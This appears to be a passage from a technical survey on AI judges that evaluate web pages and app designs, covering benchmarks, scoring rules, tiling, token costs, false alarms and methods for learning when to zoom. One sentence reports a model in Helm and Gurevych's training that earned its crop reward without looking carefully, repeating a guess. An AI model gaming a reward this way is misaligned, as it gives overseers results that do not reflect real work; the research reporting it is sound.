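*RefCraft* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent builds a web page from written instructions and screenshots of up to five other sites. The instructions might ask for the colours of one site and the layout of another. Software renders the page in a window of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels and aims to capture five to ten distinct views. It also measures the page at widths of 1,280, 768 and 390 pixels, and tests it with difficult content such as an unbroken string of 80 characters.

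These measurements cover some faults that a judge could miss in a set of views. If the page is 12 pixels too wide on a phone, the browser reports the overflow as a number, so the judge doesn't have to spot it. The judge also receives the dominant colours and font families. The prompts don't list left margins or corner radii among the measured facts, so the judge would still have to spot the uneven sections and the odd card by looking.

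The test breaks each request into about 40 requirements. Software checks 12.7% of them directly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rates the rest from 0 to 3. Before rating each one, Gemini must write down what the request requires, what it observes and how the two differ. Writing down a specific difference, such as "16 pixels instead of 24", could help it catch small flaws that a general impression of good alignment would hide. But the requirements come mainly from the request and the reference sites, so a judge that follows them may not check for accidental differences between two sections.

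Software combines the results into three scores out of 100. B is the average over all requirements, C is the completion rate of the weakest essential function, and R measures how well the page follows the reference sites. The final score S is the lowest of the three:

S = min(B, C, R)

A page with B = 80, C = 100 and R = 40 scores 40, whereas the average would be 73, so many correct details can't compensate for one serious failure. In one case, Kimi K3 built a polished news page that met many requirements and performed all its essential functions. The instructions called for a full-width layout with images and text in two columns, but the page had a single centred column. Each news item could look fine in a crop even though the page had the wrong structure.

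Ten web developers independently assessed 100 of the generated pages. For single requirements, the automatic evaluator's agreement with the developers' median rating was 0.64 (weighted kappa). Agreement was 0.72 for visual attributes but 0.47 for overall visual style, where the developers also agreed less with each other. For whole pages, the evaluator's score had a correlation of 0.747 with the developers' average score.

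### Separate criteria for each scale

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *FigmaEval*, tested AI agents that design apps and websites in Figma, a design program. The test has 84 tasks with an average of 9.3 screens each. The judge receives every screen, the task description and a summary of the file's layers. It then scores 22 criteria, several of which concern a particular scale:

- the layout within one control, such as the text and icon in a button
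- the layout within one block, such as a card or dialog
- the layout between the main parts of a screen
- the consistency of equivalent elements
- the consistency of different screens

The uneven margins are a flaw in the layout between main parts, and the odd card is a flaw in the consistency of equivalent elements. A judge that has to answer separate questions about layout and consistency can't pass the page just because each section looks tidy.

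Real designs had both kinds of fault. In one, a large image started to the right of the text column below it. In another, made by Claude Sonnet 5.5, the back button's circular background and shadow changed between two screens of the same app, though each version of the button could pass if its screen were checked alone.

The judge gets no crops and can't call tools, so it may miss such differences when they are slight. The layer summary doesn't show them, because it covers only names, nesting and counts. A Figma file also stores the exact position and corner radius of each layer. Adding those values to the summary would let a judge compare 24 with 16, or a radius of 16 with 12, without measuring anything in the picture.

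The page score is the sum of the scores on 22 criteria, with a maximum of 53 points. If an otherwise perfect page loses one of the three points for layout between main parts because of the uneven margin, its total falls from 100% to 98.1%. It may not lose even that point, since under the instructions an unimportant imperfection shouldn't automatically lower a score. The written evidence for each criterion is more useful than the score for finding faults because it identifies the screen and region.

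Huang and colleagues searched this evidence for recurring problems and found that the judges had reported misalignment or uneven spacing in 65% of runs, though this is not a count of confirmed faults. When professional designers compared two designs for the same task, the automatic scores matched their choice 76.58% of the time.

### What agreement with people measures

These four tests combine their evidence in quite different ways:

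| Test | Images the judge receives | Other evidence on the design | Page score | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenSkillEval* | Full page and 900-pixel views | None | One rating from 1 to 5 | Average mark of 2.86 out of 3 for the judge's verdicts |
| *Vision2Web* | Full prototype and full page | None | Average of block scores | Average rank correlation of 0.66 |
| *RefCraft* | Up to ten main views, plus narrow views | Browser measurements | Lowest of three scores | Kappa of 0.64 on single requirements |
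| *FigmaEval* | All screens | Layer summary | Sum of 22 criteria | Same preference in 76.58% of comparisons |

Each figure in the last column measures a different kind of agreement, so the figures can't be used to rank the judges. All of them depend heavily on large, obvious differences in quality, which makes them weak evidence of how well a judge finds small flaws.

Agreement between automatic and human scores varies by property. *LongWebBench* (2026), a test of generating long web pages, reports an overall correlation of 0.83. The correlation was 0.92 for the page's scale and length, 0.77 for its global layout and 0.74 for the hierarchy of its chapters, but only 0.60 for visual style. The paper attributes the lower figure to the subjectivity of taste and limited information about the design. Judges seem to agree with people most on properties that are visible even in a small picture of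 the page. Uneven margins count as layout, but they are much finer than the differences that determine most layout scores.

### Which part of the input helps?

None of the four tests in the table compares the same judge's results on the whole page alone, the sections alone, and both together. The practical argument for combining them is strong, but these tests don't measure how many more faults the combination finds.

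*FigmaEval* varied the scoring criteria while keeping the designs and judge models the same. A single overall score agreed with designers in 65.6% of comparisons, compared with 71.2% for scores on six broad dimensions and 76.58% for scores on the full list of 22 criteria. The explicit list therefore accounts for a gain of 11 percentage points, so an experiment with crops should keep the criteria fixed.

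When Wang and colleagues removed the browser measurements and interaction records from RefCraft but kept the screenshots, the number of requirements the evaluator couldn't settle rose from 15 to 1,987 out of 7,608. Many of these probably concerned behaviour, such as whether a button works, so the result is weak evidence about small visual flaws. In another version, the judge gave each page one overall rating, and the average score rose by 42.3 points. This version also dropped the rule that takes the lowest score, so the rise doesn't measure how many faults the judge overlooked.

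### Comparing matched regions

If software has a design or an earlier version of the page, it can pair each section with its counterpart. Fixed tiles work only while both pages have the same layout. Suppose the design is 6,000 pixels tall, and software cuts the design and the finished page into 1,500-pixel tiles. If the main heading wraps onto an extra line on the finished page and makes the first section 60 pixels taller, the later tiles no longer line up.

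The second tile of the design covers pixels 1,500 to 3,000. The second tile of the finished page shows the content from pixels 1,440 to 2,940 of the design, so it has 60 extra pixels at the top and is missing 60 at the bottom. Every later pair is misaligned in the same way, and the last 60 pixels of the finished page fall into a fifth tile that has no matching tile in the design. A judge could report faults in all of these pairs even though only the heading changed.

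Matching by content avoids this:

1. Software lists the sections of the design and their rectangles, using the page's code if possible. Otherwise a model marks them on the whole-page view.
2. It finds each section's counterpart by its heading, text or element name, rather than by its position.
3. It cuts both rectangles from the original images with the same margin around them, and keeps them at the same scale.
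4. The judge compares the two crops for differences in text, spacing, colour and shape.
5. Software compares the positions of the sections separately, and reports sections that are missing, added or out of order.

For the fifth step, it helps to separate a new shift from one that a section inherits from those above it. Suppose the finished page also has 20 extra pixels above the reviews:

| Section | Top in the design | Top on the page | Total shift | New shift |
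|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features | 900 | 960 | 60 | 60 |
| Prices | 2,300 | 2,360 | 60 | 0 |
| Reviews | 3,900 | 3,980 | 80 | 20 |
| Footer | 5,400 | 5,480 | 80 | 0 |

A section's new shift is its total shift minus that of the section above it. Four sections have moved because of only two changes. Comparing section heights then shows whether the 20 pixels come from a taller price section or a larger gap below it. A component score like the one in Vision2Web could use the new shift, so that one tall heading would no longer lower the score of every section below it.

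The matching can fail if two sections share a heading or the finished page rewords one. The crops must also include each section's outer margins. If software trims both rectangles to their content, sections that start at 24 and 16 pixels look identical, and the horizontal shift has to come from the coordinates.

Many pages have no design to compare them with, but their repeated elements can be compared with each other. Software could place all the product cards in one image at the same scale so that the judge could look for the odd one out. This could help it find the card with a 12-pixel radius and many of ScreenProof's style faults, which change only one element. The judge still needs the whole-page view, because a designer may have given one card a different shape to promote it.

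### From section scores to a page score

Averaging section scores can't register a fault that lies between sections. If the three sections with margins of 24, 24 and 16 pixels each score 5 out of 5, their average is 5. Suppose a separate look at the whole page gives its layout a 3. The page score then depends on how software combines the four numbers:

| Rule | Page score |
|---|---|
| Average of the section scores | 5.0 |
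| Average of all four scores | 4.5 |
| Half for the sections, half for the whole page | 4.0 |
| Lowest score | 3.0 |

In a plain average, the whole-page score counts for less as the page gets longer. For example, a whole-page layout score of 3 averaged with ten perfect section scores gives an overall score of 4.8. Giving the whole-page score a fixed weight avoids this.

Taking the lowest score keeps the fault visible but makes the result sensitive to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly gives a low score to 5% of flawless sections, and its errors are independent, about 40% of flawless ten-section pages will have at least one section with a low score. RefCraft's rule is less sensitive to such errors because two of its three scores are averages over several requirements. For sections, software could average the section scores, then take the lower of that average and the whole-page score.

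For repairing a page, a list of faults with coordinates is more useful than any of these scores. Section readers would report faults inside their section, and a whole-page judge would report faults between sections. The whole-page judge could also dismiss a local report, such as wide letter spacing, if every label on the page has it. Some faults will appear twice. A section reader might report that the third section's text is too close to the edge, while the whole-page judge reports that its margin is 8 pixels narrower than the others. Software should merge such reports when they refer to the same edge, or a repair model might correct the margin twice.

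## What repeated looks cost in computation and false alarms

A judge comparing sections and repeated cards at full scale has to look at parts of the same page more than once. Each extra look uses tokens and time, and gives the judge another chance to report a fault that isn't there.

### A token budget for one long page

The table counts one visual token for each block of 32 × 32 pixels on a page of 1,440 × 6,000:

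| Input | Blocks | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole page reduced to 480 × 2,000 | 15 × 63 | 945 |
| Four tiles of 1,440 × 1,500 at full scale | 4 × 45 × 47 | 8,460 |
| Reduced page and four tiles | | 9,405 |
| Reduced page and four tiles that overlap by 200 pixels | | 10,305 |

Using both the reduced page and the tiles takes ten times as many tokens as using the reduced page alone. Nearly all of the increase comes from the larger scale, because tripling the width and height gives nine times the area. A single image of the whole page at full scale takes 8,460 tokens, the same as the tiles. If a model accepts an image that large, switching to tiles plus the reduced page adds only 11% more tokens.

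The ratio is similar for other providers. At Anthropic's 28 × 28 pixels per token, the reduced page takes 1,296 tokens and the tiles take 11,232.

The example in OpenAI's cost calculator counts each block as 1.2 tokens and uses GPT-5.6 Sol's price of $4 per million input tokens. At that rate, the reduced page costs 0.45 cents and the reduced page with tiles costs 4.5 cents, or about $45 per 1,000 pages. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so 1,000 pages with tiles would cost about $113 at the same 1.2 tokens per block.

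The calculator leaves out the prompt and the model's output, which can cost more than the images. OpenAI charges $20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, five times the input price. If four tile readers and a whole-page judge each write 500 tokens, that output costs 5 cents. Sending each of them 1,000 tokens of instructions adds 2 cents.

Repeated zooming also adds input tokens, because the model receives every earlier image again at each turn. Suppose a judge starts with the reduced page and requests five crops of 900 tokens each, one at a time. The six calls use 19,170 image tokens in total, of which only 5,445 are not repeats. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for input it has cached from an earlier call. If caching covers all the repeats, the images cost as much as about 6,800 tokens at the normal price.

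Shrinking the first view doesn't always save money either. Pola's *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs* tested GPT-5.5 at two detail settings on difficult questions about images. The low setting cost 5.1 cents per question, compared with 4.5 cents for the automatic setting, because the model reasoned 1.6 times as much about the lower-detail images. Accuracy was also 13.8 points lower at the low setting.

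### Waiting time and computation

Shao and colleagues timed their TextCall experiments on the 191 V* questions, running one question at a time. The model that received its crops took an average of 4.12 seconds per question, and the model that received only a text note took 2.91. The first model received 1.8 crops per question, and processing each one added about half a second to later turns, which accounts for roughly 0.9 seconds of the 1.2-second difference.

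The medians were closer, at 3.10 and 2.49 seconds, so much of the gap between the averages comes from a minority of searches that ran long. A judge's inspection of a whole page would resemble those long searches. The model with crops took about 1.5 seconds per turn, so twenty crops in sequence would take around half a minute.

Running tile readers at the same time can be faster than running them in sequence, because none depends on another's result. Suppose each of four readers takes 4 seconds and a final whole-page call takes 3. In sequence, they take 19 seconds. If the four readers run at the same time on separate processors, the wait is 7 seconds, but the processors still do 19 seconds of work, compared with 3 for a single look. A developer with only one processor saves much less time, because the readers have to share it. The final call also can't start until the slowest reader finishes,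 and adding tiles makes it more likely that at least one reader is slow.

Writing text before a crop also takes time. Hu, Xu and Hu (2026), in *Zoom Where the Answer Looks*, timed several zooming methods on Qwen3-VL-4B with small views of 196 tokens. A method that wrote out a box's coordinates before cropping took 0.85 seconds per question. Their own method, LookZoom, took 0.25 seconds. It adds a special token to the prompt and crops the area that receives most of that token's attention, so the model doesn't have to write anything first.

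### How false alarms add up

Suppose a judge wrongly flags a clean tile with probability p, and its errors on different tiles are independent. It passes all n tiles of a clean page with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the share of clean pages with at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Tiles per page | Clean pages flagged if p is 5% | Highest p that keeps flagged pages to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 4.0% |
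| 9 | 37% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 56% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 96% | 0.25% |

Adding tiles creates more chances for a false alarm, but a small flaw usually appears in only one tile, or two if they overlap. A finer grid therefore has to improve each reader's view enough to make up for the extra false alarms.

Tiling may not make false alarms more common, because p in the formula may fall as tiles get smaller. Gemini 4 Argon flagged 18% of ScreenProof's clean pages when given each page whole. If false alarms depended only on how much content the model processes, each quarter of a page would trigger one 4.8% of the time, and the four quarters together would again give 18%. The rate rises above 18% if tiling causes new errors, such as flagging buttons that a tile boundary has cut.

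Real errors are also correlated, because the same model checks every tile with the same instructions and the tiles share a design. If a page uses unusually wide letter spacing throughout, a model that flags it in one tile will probably flag it in the next.

Suppose 10% of clean pages have an unusual style and the judge flags 41% of their tiles, but only 1% of the tiles on other clean pages. The average is still 5% per tile. With 16 tiles per page, the judge flags 23% of clean pages, compared with 56% if every tile independently had a 5% chance of being flagged. Both cases produce an average of 0.8 false reports per page, but here most of them fall on the unusual pages, which get six or seven each on average.

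Repeated checks are also less useful when their errors are correlated. If a model misunderstands a style, asking it again will often produce the same mistake. Because of this correlation, a developer can't estimate the false alarm rate for a whole page from single tiles, and has to run the full procedure on complete pages without flaws.

### A final check on the whole page

Before anyone acts on the tile reports, a judge that sees the whole page can dismiss complaints about spacing that is actually consistent or about buttons that look cut off only because a tile boundary crosses them.

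Suppose the judge reads 100 pages in 16 tiles each, and 20 of the pages contain one small flaw. The tile readers find 12 of the flaws and make about 80 false reports. If the final check rejects 80% of the false reports and keeps 90% of the true ones, the results change as follows:

| | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| True reports | 12 | 10.8 |
| False reports | 80 | 16 |
| Precision | 13% | 40% |
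| Recall | 60% | 54% |
| Clean pages flagged, with independent errors | 56% | 15% |

These rates are optimistic if the judge sees only the reduced page, where touching letters look the same as normal ones. The judge then has no visual evidence to support a correct report. If it kept only 30% of the true reports, recall would fall to 18%. The judge should therefore receive the relevant crop along with the whole page, which adds computation.

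Comparing with the rest of the page can also mislead the judge. If a stylesheet error clips the label on every card, the judge may take the clipping for a design choice because the cards all match. Consistency is good evidence against a report of odd spacing or an odd corner, but not against one of missing text.

### Selecting pages with a cheaper judge

A developer can spend less by tiling only some pages, by training a model to request crops only when they help, or by training it to do without them. For the long page, the average numbers of image tokens might be:

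| Procedure | Tokens per page |
|---|---|
| Reduced page only | 945 |
| Reduced page, and a crop of equal size on 53% of pages | about 1,440 |
| Reduced page, and four tiles on one page in five | 2,637 |
| Full-scale page in one view | 8,460 |
| Reduced page, and four tiles on every page | 9,405 |

A first judge that uses little compute can select the pages to tile, as ProofJudge did when it filtered pages for a larger model. This saves a lot of compute if most pages pass, but no later step can recover a flaw on a page that the first judge passed. If it selects 60% of the faulty pages and the tile readers find 80% of the flaws on those pages, overall recall is 48%. Recall may be lower for touching letters, since a first judge that looks only once will often miss the same flaws that made tiling necessary. Using the judge's uncertainty to decide when to look closer, as UI-Zoomer does, has the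 same weakness.

Image size is a simpler signal, and software can calculate it without a model. Hu and colleagues divided the number of pixels in the original image by the number in the reduced view. When this ratio was below 1.6, adding a crop lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 points, depending on the model. When it was above 18, the crop raised accuracy by 10.3 to 15.1 points.

The long page has a ratio of 9 and an unreduced phone screenshot has a ratio of 1, so this rule would favour cropping the long page but not the screenshot. The rule comes from questions about documents, charts and other images with text, and it accounts for detail lost when an image is reduced, not for a model's failure to find detail that is still visible. Vohra and Xu found that tiles helped Claude even with photographs it received at full size, so a low ratio isn't enough reason to rule out tiles for inspection.

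### GapSight: learning when a crop helps

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Again*, trained a small network to decide whether to crop before the main model answers. Their method, GapSight, gets its training labels from the main model's own probabilities:

1. The model receives a question and a reduced image, and software records the probability it gives to the correct answer.
2. Software adds one candidate crop at a time and records the probability again. The gain is the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one.
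3. If the best crop gives a clear gain, the example teaches the network to zoom there. If no crop helps, it teaches the network not to zoom. Software drops unclear cases or gives them less weight.
4. The network learns to predict from the reduced image and the question whether to zoom, how much a crop would help, and where to place it. The main model doesn't change.

If a crop raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. For multiple-choice questions, GapSight measures how much the correct option outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Among 58,311 questions about text, documents, charts and infographics, 40% had a crop that clearly helped.

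GapSight raised InternVL2.5-8B's average accuracy on six tests from 52.25% to 64.29% and its average number of visual tokens from 256 to 391. CropVLM, which uses a separately trained cropping model, scored 57.16% with 512 tokens. GapSight zoomed on 76.5% of questions about infographics, 35.0% of those about charts and 25.6% of those in a test of varied real-world images.

On the four text-heavy tests, GapSight corrected 107 wrong answers but made 27 right answers wrong, or 5.4% of those that had been right without a crop. A similar error on a page with no flaws would be a false alarm.

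Much of the gain came simply from adding crops. When Zhu and colleagues trained the network on random labels, accuracy on the four tests was 64.00%, compared with about 58.2% without crops and 71.57% with the proper labels. The choice of crop also mattered, and it depended on the model using the crop. A crop selected for one model kept on average only 44% of its benefit when another model used it, so a developer who changes the judge model would probably have to retrain the network.

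Zhu and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a single view with as many tokens as GapSight uses. Results from Hu and colleagues, who rebuilt GapSight because its code wasn't public, show why this matters. The table gives average accuracy for Qwen3-VL-4B on five tests:

| Method | Up to 196 tokens in total | Up to 392 tokens in total |
|---|---|---|
| One larger view | 65.0% | 78.8% |
| Two views, GapSight | 56.1% | 71.0% |
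| Two views, LookZoom | 72.0% | 81.6% |

A single larger view beat this version of GapSight at both sizes, although GapSight uses fewer tokens when it doesn't zoom. LookZoom beat the larger view. It learns crop locations from the model's attention when the model answers from a much sharper image, and the model then gets extra training in reading the crops. LookZoom zooms on every question, so its advantage comes from better crops rather than from skipping unnecessary ones.

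For interface flaws, the labels could come from pages with faults added to their code, and from clean pages where a crop only lowers the judge's confidence that nothing is wrong. But GapSight chooses a region partly from the question, and a general request to find flaws has no specific target. It also adds only one crop, and at full scale a 945-token crop shows a ninth of the long page, so flaws elsewhere would go unchecked.

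### Learning to zoom by contrast

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can teach it to stop zooming, because at first it uses the tool badly and answers more accurately without it. Shao and colleagues saw this when they trained a model that received the crops it requested. By step 300, the model had stopped calling the tool. Helm and Gurevych (2026), in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, added a reward for informative crops that doesn't require marked regions or worked examples.

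When the model answers correctly after a zoom, software treats its crop as a good one and generates a wrong crop from another part of the image. It then calculates how probable the model's own text after the zoom would have been with each crop. If P is the probability with the real crop and P′ the probability with the wrong one, the basic reward is:

log(2P / (P + P′))

The reward is zero if the two crops make the text equally probable, and it rises towards ln 2 (about 0.69) as the wrong crop makes the text less probable. In practice, software applies the formula to each token, limits extreme values and adds a small multiple of the result to the reward for a correct answer.

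The wrong crop doesn't overlap the real one for the first 30% of training. Their overlap (IoU) then grows steadily to 0.175, which makes them harder to tell apart. When Helm and Gurevych used only non-overlapping wrong crops, the model learned to earn the reward without looking carefully. In one example, it guessed that a backpack was black, cropped a fifth of the image and repeated its guess. The model trained with harder wrong crops zoomed in closely and correctly answered that the backpack was blue.

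The method is sensitive to the final overlap. At 0.175, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 75.40% across V*, both versions of HR-Bench and MME-RealWorld, a test of high-resolution real-world images. It averaged 73.34% at 0.15 and 65.53% at 0.20.

Most of the improvement came from training rather than zooming:

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57.57% | 13.15% |
| Trained without a tool | 72.56% | not tested |
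| Trained with the contrastive reward | 73.73% | 75.40% |
| The same, after further training on harder questions | 73.97% | 77.06% |

In the last row, using the tool added 3.1 points. That model zooms only once per question but did slightly better than Mini-o3, which can zoom many times and averaged 76.13%. Even before the further training, it scored higher than Mini-o3 when Mini-o3 was limited to fewer than about 16 tool calls. Training with the tool took 35.9 hours on eight processors, compared with 24.7 without it. Training with a simpler tool reward still took 34.5 hours, so most of the extra time went into producing longer answers with crops.

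The results were less consistent with other models. After further training, InternVL3.5-8B reached 73.00%, slightly ahead of versions trained with simpler tool rewards. With Gemma 4 E4B, the contrastive reward gave the weakest results of the three tool rewards Helm and Gurevych compared, and they lacked the resources to complete the further training.

### Odd cells and needless zooms

Helm and Gurevych also built a test from grids of up to 16 × 16 pictures of muffins and chihuahuas, which look alike from a distance. In one task, the model must identify the picture in a given cell. In the other, it must find the only muffin among the chihuahuas, which is closer to finding an odd button on a page because the model isn't told where to look.

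On the largest grids, the fully trained model identified the contents of a named cell 78.25% of the time with the zoom tool and 58.75% without it. When it had to search for the odd muffin, it succeeded only 24.25% of the time. Mini-o3 found it 19.88% of the time, even with up to 32 zooms. A model trained with a simpler reward, a fixed bonus for zooming before a correct answer, found it 34.00% of the time. More zooms didn't make up for not being told where to look, which supports showing an inspector every tile instead of letting it search.

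The test also shows that crops should be generous, because cutting off part of the target evidently did more harm than including some of its surroundings. Across eight models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of the target that fell inside the crop, but only 0.43 with the share of the crop that the target filled.

Helm and Gurevych didn't try to teach the model when to zoom, and it zoomed even when one picture filled the whole image. On 100 such images, each 8,192 pixels wide, it called the zoom tool 99% of the time. In 96% of the zooms, it enlarged the cell number in the corner. It answered only 72% of the questions correctly. On all the single-picture images, it scored 74.25% with the tool and 79.00% without. A small penalty for using the tool made the model stop zooming.

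Another approach, which FaithTwI also used, is to train on questions that need the tool. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses one copy of a model to write questions about images and another to answer them with and without tools. The first copy earns more reward when tools make a bigger difference to accuracy. Over three rounds, this raised the average score of a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven tests from 36.6% to 43.7%. Its score on V* rose from 72.7% to 78.5%, but the paper lists the same 78.5% for the original model, so the gain only made up for what the model had lost in an earlier stage of training on worked examples.

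### Training instead of zooming

The third way to save computation is to train a model to find small details in a single look. Wei and colleagues did this, using crops only to prepare the training questions. Helm and Gurevych's results support trying this before adding crops, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points when trained without a tool, compared with 17.8 in the first stage of training with one.

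This removes the extra turns and repeated images. On the long page, though, the judge would still need the full-scale view to find the smallest flaws, and that view takes 8,460 tokens instead of 945.
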